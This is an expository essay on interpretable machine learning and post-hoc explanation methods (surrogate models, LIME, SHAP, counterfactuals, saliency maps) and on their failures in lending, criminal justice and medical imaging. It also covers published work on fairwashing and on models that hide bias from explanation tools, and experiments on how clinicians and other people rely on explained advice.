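If many models are equally good, choosing one of them is partly arbitrary. Suppose one model makes 300 errors on 1,000 people and another makes 320. They disagree about at least 20 people, and about 620 if they never make the same mistake. The 2023 paper gives an upper limit for the average disagreement across the whole set of good models, which is 47.5% of people when the best error is 0.30 and θ is 0.02. Actual disagreement can be far lower, but it rose in most of the 12 data sets as the researchers added noise, so the noise that makes a readable model possible also makes the choice of model more arbitrary.

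This weakens one of the main attractions of readable models. In the FICO example, logistic regression and the two-layer additive model are both readable and about equally accurate. Logistic regression relies most on how much of their revolving credit borrowers use, while the additive model hardly uses that input. A lender using logistic regression might refuse a borrower close to her credit limit, while a lender using the additive model might accept her. The first lender could tell her exactly why its model refused her, but that reason would not show that she is a bad risk, because a model about as accurate accepted her.

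Black boxes have the same problem. The boosted trees and the support vector machine in the FICO example also relied on different inputs, so faithful explanations of the two would not match. In *CASHomon Sets* (2026), Ewald, Binder and colleagues searched for good models across several classes at once and found that an input's importance can vary substantially between classes. They question the common practice of interpreting data through a single model class. Rudin and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Alexander D'Amour and others, which found that changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the training, could dramatically alter how large medical and language models behaved.

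Averaging many models makes predictions less arbitrary. Rudin and colleagues cite work by A. Feder Cooper and others, who found that averaging models trained on different samples removed some of the unfairness researchers had been measuring in standard data sets. But the average of a hundred small trees is not a small tree, so an organisation may have to choose between a stable model and a readable one.

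Rudin replies that having many good models is an advantage, because experts can choose among them for reasons that aren't in the training data. A doctor may insist that the predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises, and a court may want the smallest gap in errors between groups. Given a list of good models, a program can check each one against such a requirement without repeating the search. People can also browse the list with an interactive tool and reject models that contradict what they know.

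This only partly answers the charge of arbitrariness. Each requirement rules out some models and gives a reason for the choice, but several may remain that give the same person different predictions. The freedom to choose can also serve the organisation more than the people it judges. A lender could pick the tree that turns away the customers it least wants, and that tree would look as accurate as the others. Rudin and colleagues also suggest calculating the highest and lowest prediction that any good model gives for a person. A range from 20% to 60% would give a parole board a clear reason not to rely on any single score.

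## How stand-in models and feature attributions work and fail

An organisation that doesn't want to search for a readable model can keep its black box and explain each prediction afterwards. Rudin's second and third premises are that such explanations don't match what the black box computes and that they leave out too much. Both premises apply much better to some kinds of explanation than to others.

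### Stand-in models

The simplest way to explain a black box is to build a small model that imitates it. An analyst runs the black box on a set of cases, then fits a short rule list or small tree to its predictions instead of the real outcomes. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models agree. If they agree on 900 of 1,000 cases, the fidelity is 90%.

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", and that 90% fidelity isn't good enough because if a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, people can't trust any of them.

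That argument is a little too strong, because anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree about a particular person. But fidelity is a weak measure for another reason. Suppose a lender's black box refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants. A stand-in that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time and explains none of the refusals.

A stand-in can also match a black box's predictions for the wrong reasons. Suppose a black box scores people's risk of arrest by age alone, giving 8 points at age 20 and 2 points at age 30 or older. Half the people in group A are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. An analyst fits a linear stand-in that uses age and group. It starts at 2 points, adds 3 for group A, and adds 0.3 for each year under 30 or subtracts 0.3 for each year over 30. It reproduces every score, but it uses group, which the black box ignores.

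| Person | Black box (age only) | Stand-in (age and group) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, aged 20 | 8 | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 |
| Group A, aged 40 | 2 | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 |
| Group B, aged 30 | 2 | 2 |

The stand-in has 100% fidelity, yet it gives weight to group membership, which the black box never uses. Its straight line can't follow the black box's age curve, and the group term compensates for the mismatch.

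Rudin thinks ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a linear model with a race term to COMPAS scores. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a rule that predicts arrest "because they are black" could imitate a black box that uses only age and criminal history. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. ProPublica's regression can still usefully summarize how scores differed between Black and white defendants with similar records, although the comparison would be distorted too if the regression modeled the effect of age incorrectly. Changing a person's race while holding everything else fixed would directly test whether race affects the score, but outsiders can't do this because they can't run COMPAS.

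A dishonest company can also choose a stand-in that makes its model look fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They adapted the search behind CORELS, the rule-list program, so that it also penalises any gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The program then produces many rule lists that imitate the black box, and the company can show an auditor whichever it likes. In tests on 32,561 census records and 6,167 records of Florida defendants, they found rule lists that imitated the black boxes closely but were considerably less unfair.

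A stand-in model can agree with a black box on most decisions and still misrepresent its disparity between groups. Suppose a black box approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A stand-in that approves 100 more women but otherwise makes the same decisions has 90% fidelity and no gap. One that instead approves 100 fewer women also has 90% fidelity, but its gap is 40 points.

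Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that these stand-ins, which make a black box look fairer than it is, also work for people outside the group they were built to explain and can carry over to other black boxes. They conclude that fairwashing will be difficult to detect, and propose measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity stand-ins. In the example that range is 0 to 40 points, so 90% fidelity is almost no evidence of fairness, and an auditor should count the black box's own approvals instead.

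### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) tries to imitate the black box only in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it would explain why a program put a message in a certain category:

1. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the message by removing words at random. For tabular data, it adds random noise to the numbers.
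2. It runs the black box on every copy.
3. It weights each copy by its nearness to the original, using the formula exp(−D²/σ²). D is the distance from the original and σ (sigma) sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02.
4. It picks a few words and fits a linear model to the black box's predictions, using only those words and the weights from step 3. The coefficients are the explanation.

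LIME can expose real faults. One program sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on new posts from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation didn't have to be perfectly faithful to reveal this fault, and a developer could confirm it by deleting the words and running the program again.

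A borrower who wants to know why a lender refused her needs an accurate explanation, but Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. If the black box curves sharply even close to her case, no linear model will fit it well. They suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the black box on altered copies of the case and showing the result to the user, so the borrower would at least know when the explanation is poor.

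LIME's random copies also make its explanations uncertain, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this. Users can check by running LIME several times and seeing whether the same inputs rank highest. Using more copies makes the result steadier, but the user still has to choose σ, which sets the width of the neighbourhood. A narrow neighbourhood may contain too few useful copies, while a wide one includes cases unlike the borrower's.

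Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that instability is unavoidable when a simple model approximates a complex one. Similar cases can get very different explanations even when the prediction is the same. But some of these differences accurately reflect the complex model. If a black box refuses anyone with high debt or a recent default, two similar borrowers may be refused for different reasons. Repeated runs on the same borrower are therefore a fairer test of LIME's stability than comparisons between similar borrowers.

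### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

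M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the program's expected prediction given only the inputs in S, so the last bracket is the change in that prediction from adding i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The credit for i is therefore the average change from adding i, over every possible order of the inputs.

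Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that give each input one number and add them up, only this formula has three properties:

- The credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.
- An input that is missing from the case gets no credit.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its credit doesn't fall.

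LIME's weights don't guarantee these properties. With different weights, the same kind of regression estimates the Shapley values.

The proof doesn't specify what v(S) should be. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the program has to fill them in. The conditional version uses values that usually go with the known ones. The interventional version draws values from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but mostly approximated it by assuming independent inputs, which gives the interventional version.

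*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a two-input model, f = x1, which ignores x2. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. The table gives v(S) when both are 1.

| Inputs known | Conditional version | Interventional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0.5 |
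| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x2 is the one known feature. In the conditional version, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so the expected prediction is 1. In the interventional version, x1 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected prediction stays at 0.5.

In the conditional version, whichever input comes first raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1 and gets the full 0.5 credit. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each averages 0.25. In the interventional version, x1 adds 0.5 in both orders and x2 adds nothing, so their credits are 0.5 and 0. The credits add up to 0.5 in both versions, as they should, but the conditional version credits x2, which the model never uses.

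Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is right because the model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. They note that the SHAP software's method for tree models has since changed accordingly. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's original developers, reply that which version to use depends on the purpose.

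"True to the Model or True to the Data?" compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. The interventional version ignores correlations between inputs, and the observational version accounts for them. The paper tested both on a logistic regression trained to predict loan default. It ranked each applicant's inputs by their credit and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much more when the replacements followed the interventional ranking, so that version is better for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

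The conditional version did better in a test on gene-expression records from leukaemia patients. Researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. This suits a biologist who wants to find every gene that carries information, including those a particular model skipped. The conditional version could also help auditors and regulators check whether a model that leaves out race depends on it through proxies. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a mortality model, the conditional version still gave it credit because it was correlated with the remaining inputs. But a defendant who saw race in the list would wrongly conclude that the formula contains it.

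Both versions have problems. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the conditional version needs a further model of how the inputs relate, while the interventional version runs the black box on cases unlike any in its data. In the example, it has to run the model with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, a combination that never occurs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version that uses knowledge of which inputs cause which. If x1 causes x2, x1 gets a credit of 0.5 and x2 gets 0, but if x2 causes x1, each gets 0.25. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper name the version it uses, and doing the same would be a sensible minimum for a lender.

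The credits are also hard to compute. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard, meaning that no known method computes them quickly in general. Programs therefore usually sample the sets, which adds random error. For models built from decision trees, Tree SHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute the credits exactly, without sampling, but somebody still has to choose what "missing" means and which people to use for comparison.

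Feature attributions can change a lot with the comparison group. Suppose a risk score falls by 1 point for every $1,000 of income, and a borrower earns $50,000. Her income adds 10 points of risk if the lender compares her with all applicants, who earn $60,000 on average, and 30 points if it compares her with approved applicants, who earn $80,000 on average. Both figures are correct, but the approved group is probably the better baseline for explaining a refusal.

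### Models that hide their bias

LIME and SHAP run the black box on artificial cases, so a dishonest developer can exploit the ways these differ from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated entirely by race or gender on real cases but behaved harmlessly on the artificial ones. Their data covered 6,172 Florida defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants.

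LIME gave a harmless input the most credit in nearly every test case. SHAP was more robust but still ranked the wrong input first in most cases. SHAP's credits must add up to the whole prediction, so it tends to spread them over several inputs when none clearly dominates, and some credit can stay with race or gender.

The deception fails if the model can't tell artificial cases from real ones, so one defence is to make the artificial cases more realistic. Researchers have proposed versions of SHAP that use only plausible combinations of inputs, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence. An auditor with real records can more simply compare the model's decisions for different groups, which would reveal the discrimination because the rigged models still discriminate when they judge real people. The study is strong evidence against accepting a LIME or SHAP report as proof of fairness from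 a company that has a reason to cheat, but it provides little evidence about how often the methods mislead an honest developer.

### What feature credits leave open

Even exact feature attributions may not answer the user's question. Suppose two models use debt as their only input, and both predict an average default risk of 20% and a 30% risk for a borrower with $10,000 of debt. SHAP attributes the difference of 10 percentage points to debt in both models. If she had $9,000 of debt, one model would predict a 28% risk and the other 32%. The identical attributions therefore don't show whether paying off some of the debt would lower her predicted risk.

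Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general limit on methods such as SHAP. Their theorem covers methods whose credits add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline, and whose credits for a sum of two models are the sums of the credits for each. If the class of models is flexible enough, then for any credit and any behaviour near the case, the class contains a model with both. Someone who has only the credits therefore can't do better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise the prediction.

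The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that lenders and hospitals often train them. Credits are also easier to interpret when something is known about the model. In a linear model with no interactions, a positive credit for an above-average debt does mean that less debt lowers the risk. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs, and suggests giving credit to groups of inputs instead. In the two-input example, both versions of SHAP give x1 and x2 a combined credit of 0.5, so the two versions agree once the inputs are grouped.

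In practice, these problems often appear as conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they had seen explanation methods disagree in their daily work. Some disagreement is legitimate, because LIME describes how the prediction changes near the case while SHAP compares the prediction with an average, but that doesn't help a lender who has to put one reason in a letter.

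*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the black box so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This gives users more consistent explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The training also changes the model, and an organisation willing to do that could consider an inherently interpretable model instead.

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on real data. Nobody knows the correct credits for such data, so they checked whether the credits were consistent with how the models behaved when an input changed. They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and 85 to predict wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 and 27 models respectively. The table shows how often each check failed.

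| Expected behaviour | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top input moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top input, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top inputs, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
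| Changing inputs with almost no credit has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two inputs are in proportion to their credits | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The rankings were far better than random, but the size of an input's credit was a poor guide to the size of its effect. When SHAP ranked different inputs highest for two models, the models usually didn't differ in the way the explanations implied. LIME ranked the same input highest for almost every model. Spieker and colleagues can't tell whether the top-ranked inputs really dominate or LIME hides differences between models.

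They also warn that a failed check doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong. Suppose a score adds 3 points for each late payment and 1 point for each $1,000 of debt. A borrower has the average number of late payments and $10,000 more debt than average. SHAP correctly gives debt 10 points and late payments none, even though one more late payment would raise her score three times as much as another $1,000 of debt. The checks test whether the credits predict the effect of a small change, which SHAP doesn't guarantee. But many people will read a list of credits that way, so the failures still matter.

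### Counterfactuals

Running a model on altered inputs shows how the change affects its output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that reverses the decision. To find one, a program needs a penalty for changing each input and a list of inputs that can't change, such as age. It searches for the change with the lowest total penalty that reverses the decision, then runs the black box on the altered case to confirm the reversal.

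Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong doesn't apply to a counterfactual, because running the altered case through the black box confirms it. Interventional SHAP credits, if computed exactly, also correctly describe a particular average of the model's outputs. Leonelli goes too far in writing that LIME and SHAP have no formal relationship to the model, since SHAP's formula defines one. But he is right that a borrower who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing a summary, not the model itself.

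A true explanation can still be unhelpful, because only the borrower knows which of several possible changes is easiest for her. Rudin points out that lenders would struggle to collect that information, and that it can shift while she is working toward a change, for instance if a raise is harder to get than she expected.

A lender can answer much of this objection by offering several counterfactuals, or by letting the applicant try out changes on its website. She can then choose without telling anyone how hard each change would be for her. But changing one input in real life often changes others. A new job may raise her income but also reset her months with her current employer, and the model may reject her again. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies. A counterfactual is therefore a reliable guide only if it accounts for such side effects and the lender agrees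 to honour it.

The lender also chooses which counterfactuals to show. Suppose its model counts race against an applicant, and she would have got the loan if she had owed $5,000 less or if she had been white. The lender can truthfully tell her only about the debt, and she may never learn that the model uses race, which she would see if the model were readable.

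## What saliency maps show in medical images

A credit file has a few dozen named inputs, so an explanation can list the ones that affected the decision. A chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, and no single pixel means anything by itself, so developers often explain image classifiers with saliency maps, also called heat maps. Rudin uses these maps as her main example of explanations that leave out too much.

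### How a program computes a map

The simplest saliency maps use gradients. An image classifier gives each class, such as pneumonia, a score. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which that score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter, and the map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the gradients are the weights w₁ and w₂. In a deep network, the gradients differ from image to image.

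Saliency maps often drop the gradient's sign. If a bright spot in the lung raises the pneumonia score in one network and lowers it by the same amount in another, the two maps show the spot identically.

Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer. Each map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the grid is typically 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

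1. For each feature map, the program computes how much the class score changes as the values in the map rise. The average over the grid is that map's weight.
2. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell.
3. It sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the image.

Suppose one feature map responds to hazy patches and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to sharp lines and has a weight of 1. A cell with a haze value of 4 and no lines gets 4 × 0.5 = 2. A cell with a line value of 2 and no haze gets 2 × 1 = 2. Both cells have the same colour on the heat map, so a radiologist can't tell that the network found haze in one and lines in the other.

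Rudin shows a picture of a dog beside two saliency maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they can't explain why the network would choose the dog over the flute. She adds that researchers usually show only the map for the correct class, which hides this problem. Her example shows that a sensible-looking map is weak evidence of sensible reasoning, though one picture can't establish how often maps for different classes look alike.

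### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on a network's trained weights by replacing the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing the maps before and after. A map that stays the same when all the weights are random can't show what the network learned.

| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights |
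|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the score for each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of feature maps | Map changes |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Gradients multiplied by the pixel values, or by their difference from a blank image | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled |

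In another test, they shuffled the training labels so the network could only memorise them. It got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result, arguing that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images. The study used images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps marked the object that mattered and differed from those of a random network, and both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient passed the test. This shows that Guided Backprop doesn't always ignore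 the network, but an analyst with an ordinary photograph of one main object still can't tell whether its map shows the network's reasoning or just the object's outline.

The methods that passed have done worse on other tests. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes an experiment by Sara Hooker and colleagues, who deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest and retrained the network without them. Several methods did hardly better than a random ranking. Later researchers found that replacing the deleted pixels with a fixed value can distort such results, so exactly how badly the methods failed is uncertain.

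### The word "portable"

Hospitals want to know what a network responds to because it can score well on a test by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the disease. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reason* that performance measures can miss a shortcut when the test images come from the same source as the training images.

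In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what they showed, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the images from those two places.

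To check whether the network was using the hospital as a shortcut, the researchers built training sets that differed only in each hospital's pneumonia rate. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

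A separate network could identify the hospital in 99.95% of the NIH images. Heat maps for single images marked the most obvious clue, a metal token that technicians place in the corner to show left and right. But on average, 36 of the 49 squares in the grid were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would have left the shortcut in place.

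The "portable" label that Rudin mentions comes from heat maps in John Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* Technicians take portable X-rays of patients who are too sick to leave their beds, so the label is a sign of serious illness. In one patient with an enlarged heart, the map highlighted the heart and the word "PORTABLE". For another patient, the network predicted a 2.4% risk of pneumonia, twice the average in the dataset. On that map, the suspicious patch in the lung appeared as evidence against pneumonia, while the label and the edges of the image appeared as evidence for it.

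These maps suggest a shortcut but don't prove one, because the NIH data don't record which X-rays were portable and Zech's post reports no test with the label removed. In the published study, a network could perfectly separate X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on the wards. The emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours and distinctive text, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves.

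### Comparing maps with radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), tested whether saliency maps mark the places where radiologists see disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs, and the team compared the outlines with maps from seven saliency methods. Grad-CAM matched the outlines best, but all seven methods did worse than other radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM's maps also matched worse when the network was less confident, which is when a doctor would most want to check the network's reasoning.

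Part of the gap probably comes from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Suppose a nodule measures 32 by 32 pixels and lies across the corner where four cells meet. If the map marks all four cells, it covers 4,096 pixels, and the nodule fills only a quarter of them. The overlap score is therefore low even though the map marks the right location.

A saliency map may match the lesion outlines poorly because it misrepresents the network, or because the network really does use something outside the lesion. A good match is ambiguous too. Some developers train networks so that their maps overlap more with the lesion, but *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns that better overlap doesn't make the maps more faithful. Its example is a set of brain scans in which networks can predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the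 tumour.

To measure faithfulness more directly, researchers cover one part of the image at a time and record how much the score changes. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) covered each of the 256 squares in a 16 by 16 grid, then compared the squares' ranking by effect on the score with their ranking on the heat map. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings agree completely, and 0 that they are unrelated. For Grad-CAM on two standard networks, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.14, close to the 0.21 and 0.17 that an earlier study had found on different X-rays. The heat map therefore gives some information about which squares affect the score, but the square it marks most strongly is often not the one with the largest effect.

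These tests have their own faults. The network may react to a grey square in the middle of a lung because it is unlike anything in the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that results depend on the size of the covered patch, what replaces it and which class's score the researchers track. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* used a related test, which reveals the image gradually, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest, and measures how quickly the prediction recovers. Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on chest X-rays, below the 0.683 of a random order, although its maps looked more focused than those of the highest-scoring method. The researchers concluded that people should use the test with caution, but the focused maps may also have been wrong.

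The problem persists in newer systems. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested medical vision-language models, which take an image and answer in words. It checked whether their heat maps overlapped with the finding more than with misplaced boxes, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the marked squares changed the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one check. Conventional networks trained on chest X-rays passed all three, although the correlations of about 0.2 suggest that the checks are easy to pass.

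### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Saliency maps have nevertheless helped people catch bad models. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many developers had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources to predict the disease. Saliency maps highlighted text markers near the edges of the X-rays. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports that when the team swapped the text between positive and negative images, they found that performance depended on the markers. Changing the data made a large difference, unlike changing the network's design.

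The swap was essential because a map can mark a shortcut that the network doesn't use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in networks' training images for *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one case they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They then scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical.

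On X-rays with the tag, plain gradient maps scored 0.65 for the network that relied on it and 0.56 for a sound network that ignored it. On dog photographs, they scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one. A tag is a sharp, high-contrast object, and the maps tended to mark it whether or not the network relied on it.

A user who doesn't know about the tag has a harder task, because she may be looking at X-rays without it, where no map can mark it. For three of the four gradient methods, the faulty network's maps of X-rays without the tag differed from the sound network's, with similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39. But a hospital that has bought one network has no sound copy to compare it with. A blur planted in the background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it, because it has no clear edge or location for a map to mark.

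The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned of possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
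| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The saliency maps made people a little more doubtful about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. People rejected it only when they used the concept test, and only after a warning. The concept test measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined with example images, so the user has to think of the shortcut first.

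*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. This is compatible with the 2022 experiment, because a map can contain traces of a shortcut that a statistical comparison detects and a person misses. Better tools might one day use those traces, but a doctor looking at a coloured X-ray does not have such tools.

### Debugging and diagnosis

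The evidence supports using saliency maps to look for faults across many images. Zech and colleagues averaged the maps of 100 X-rays and found that the corners contributed strongly to recognising the hospital, a pattern that would be easy to dismiss as noise in one map. A developer who sees such a pattern can cover or swap the region, run the network again, and test it on images from another hospital. If the map was misleading, she has lost only an afternoon of work. Even if the maps look fine, she still has to test the network on images from another hospital, because the maps may have missed a fault.

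Using a map to justify one patient's diagnosis is much harder to defend. There is usually no second check, and Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes Saporta's team as concluding that the maps are not yet reliable enough for this purpose. Even a perfectly accurate map would not show how the network interpreted the area it marks, which is what a radiologist most needs to examine. If one network classifies a lung nodule as cancer and another classifies it as harmless, both maps may mark the same nodule. Networks that compare image regions with known examples are designed to show what the network takes the nodule to look like and what that appearance means for the diagnosis.

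## What people do with explanations and with readable models

A radiologist looking at a heat map still has to decide whether to believe the network. Supporters of post-hoc explanations and supporters of readable models both say their approach will help her accept good advice and reject bad advice. Experiments can test this by giving people the same advice, varying only how much of the model they see, and counting how often they are right.

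Overreliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either would alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, a model diagnoses 85, and both are wrong about the same 5. If the doctor always accepts the model's answer, she gets 85 right, the same as the model alone. If she always knew which of them to believe, she would get 95 right. To do better than the model, she has to overrule it on some of the 10 patients about whom only she is right, and on fewer of the 15 about whom only the model is right.

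### Explained advice

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians did two cases unaided and six with advice from a model, which the researchers had deliberately biased in three of the six. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the advice.

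The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. The normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This interval doesn't rule out explanations recovering more than half of the loss, but clinicians who saw them with the biased model still did much worse than with no model.

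When the model is good, most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the model's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but that further gain could easily be due to chance.

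According to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), many earlier studies looked more encouraging because explanations moved people closer to the model's accuracy, but the model alone was still more accurate. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an explained model, while the model alone scored 87.0%, so leaving the decision to the model would have been the best policy.

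Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as the words that LIME marked as most influential. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the answer and the confidence reached 89%, which is complementary performance, and those who also saw the influential words reached 88%. The explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either, and passages chosen by one of the researchers worked no better than LIME's.

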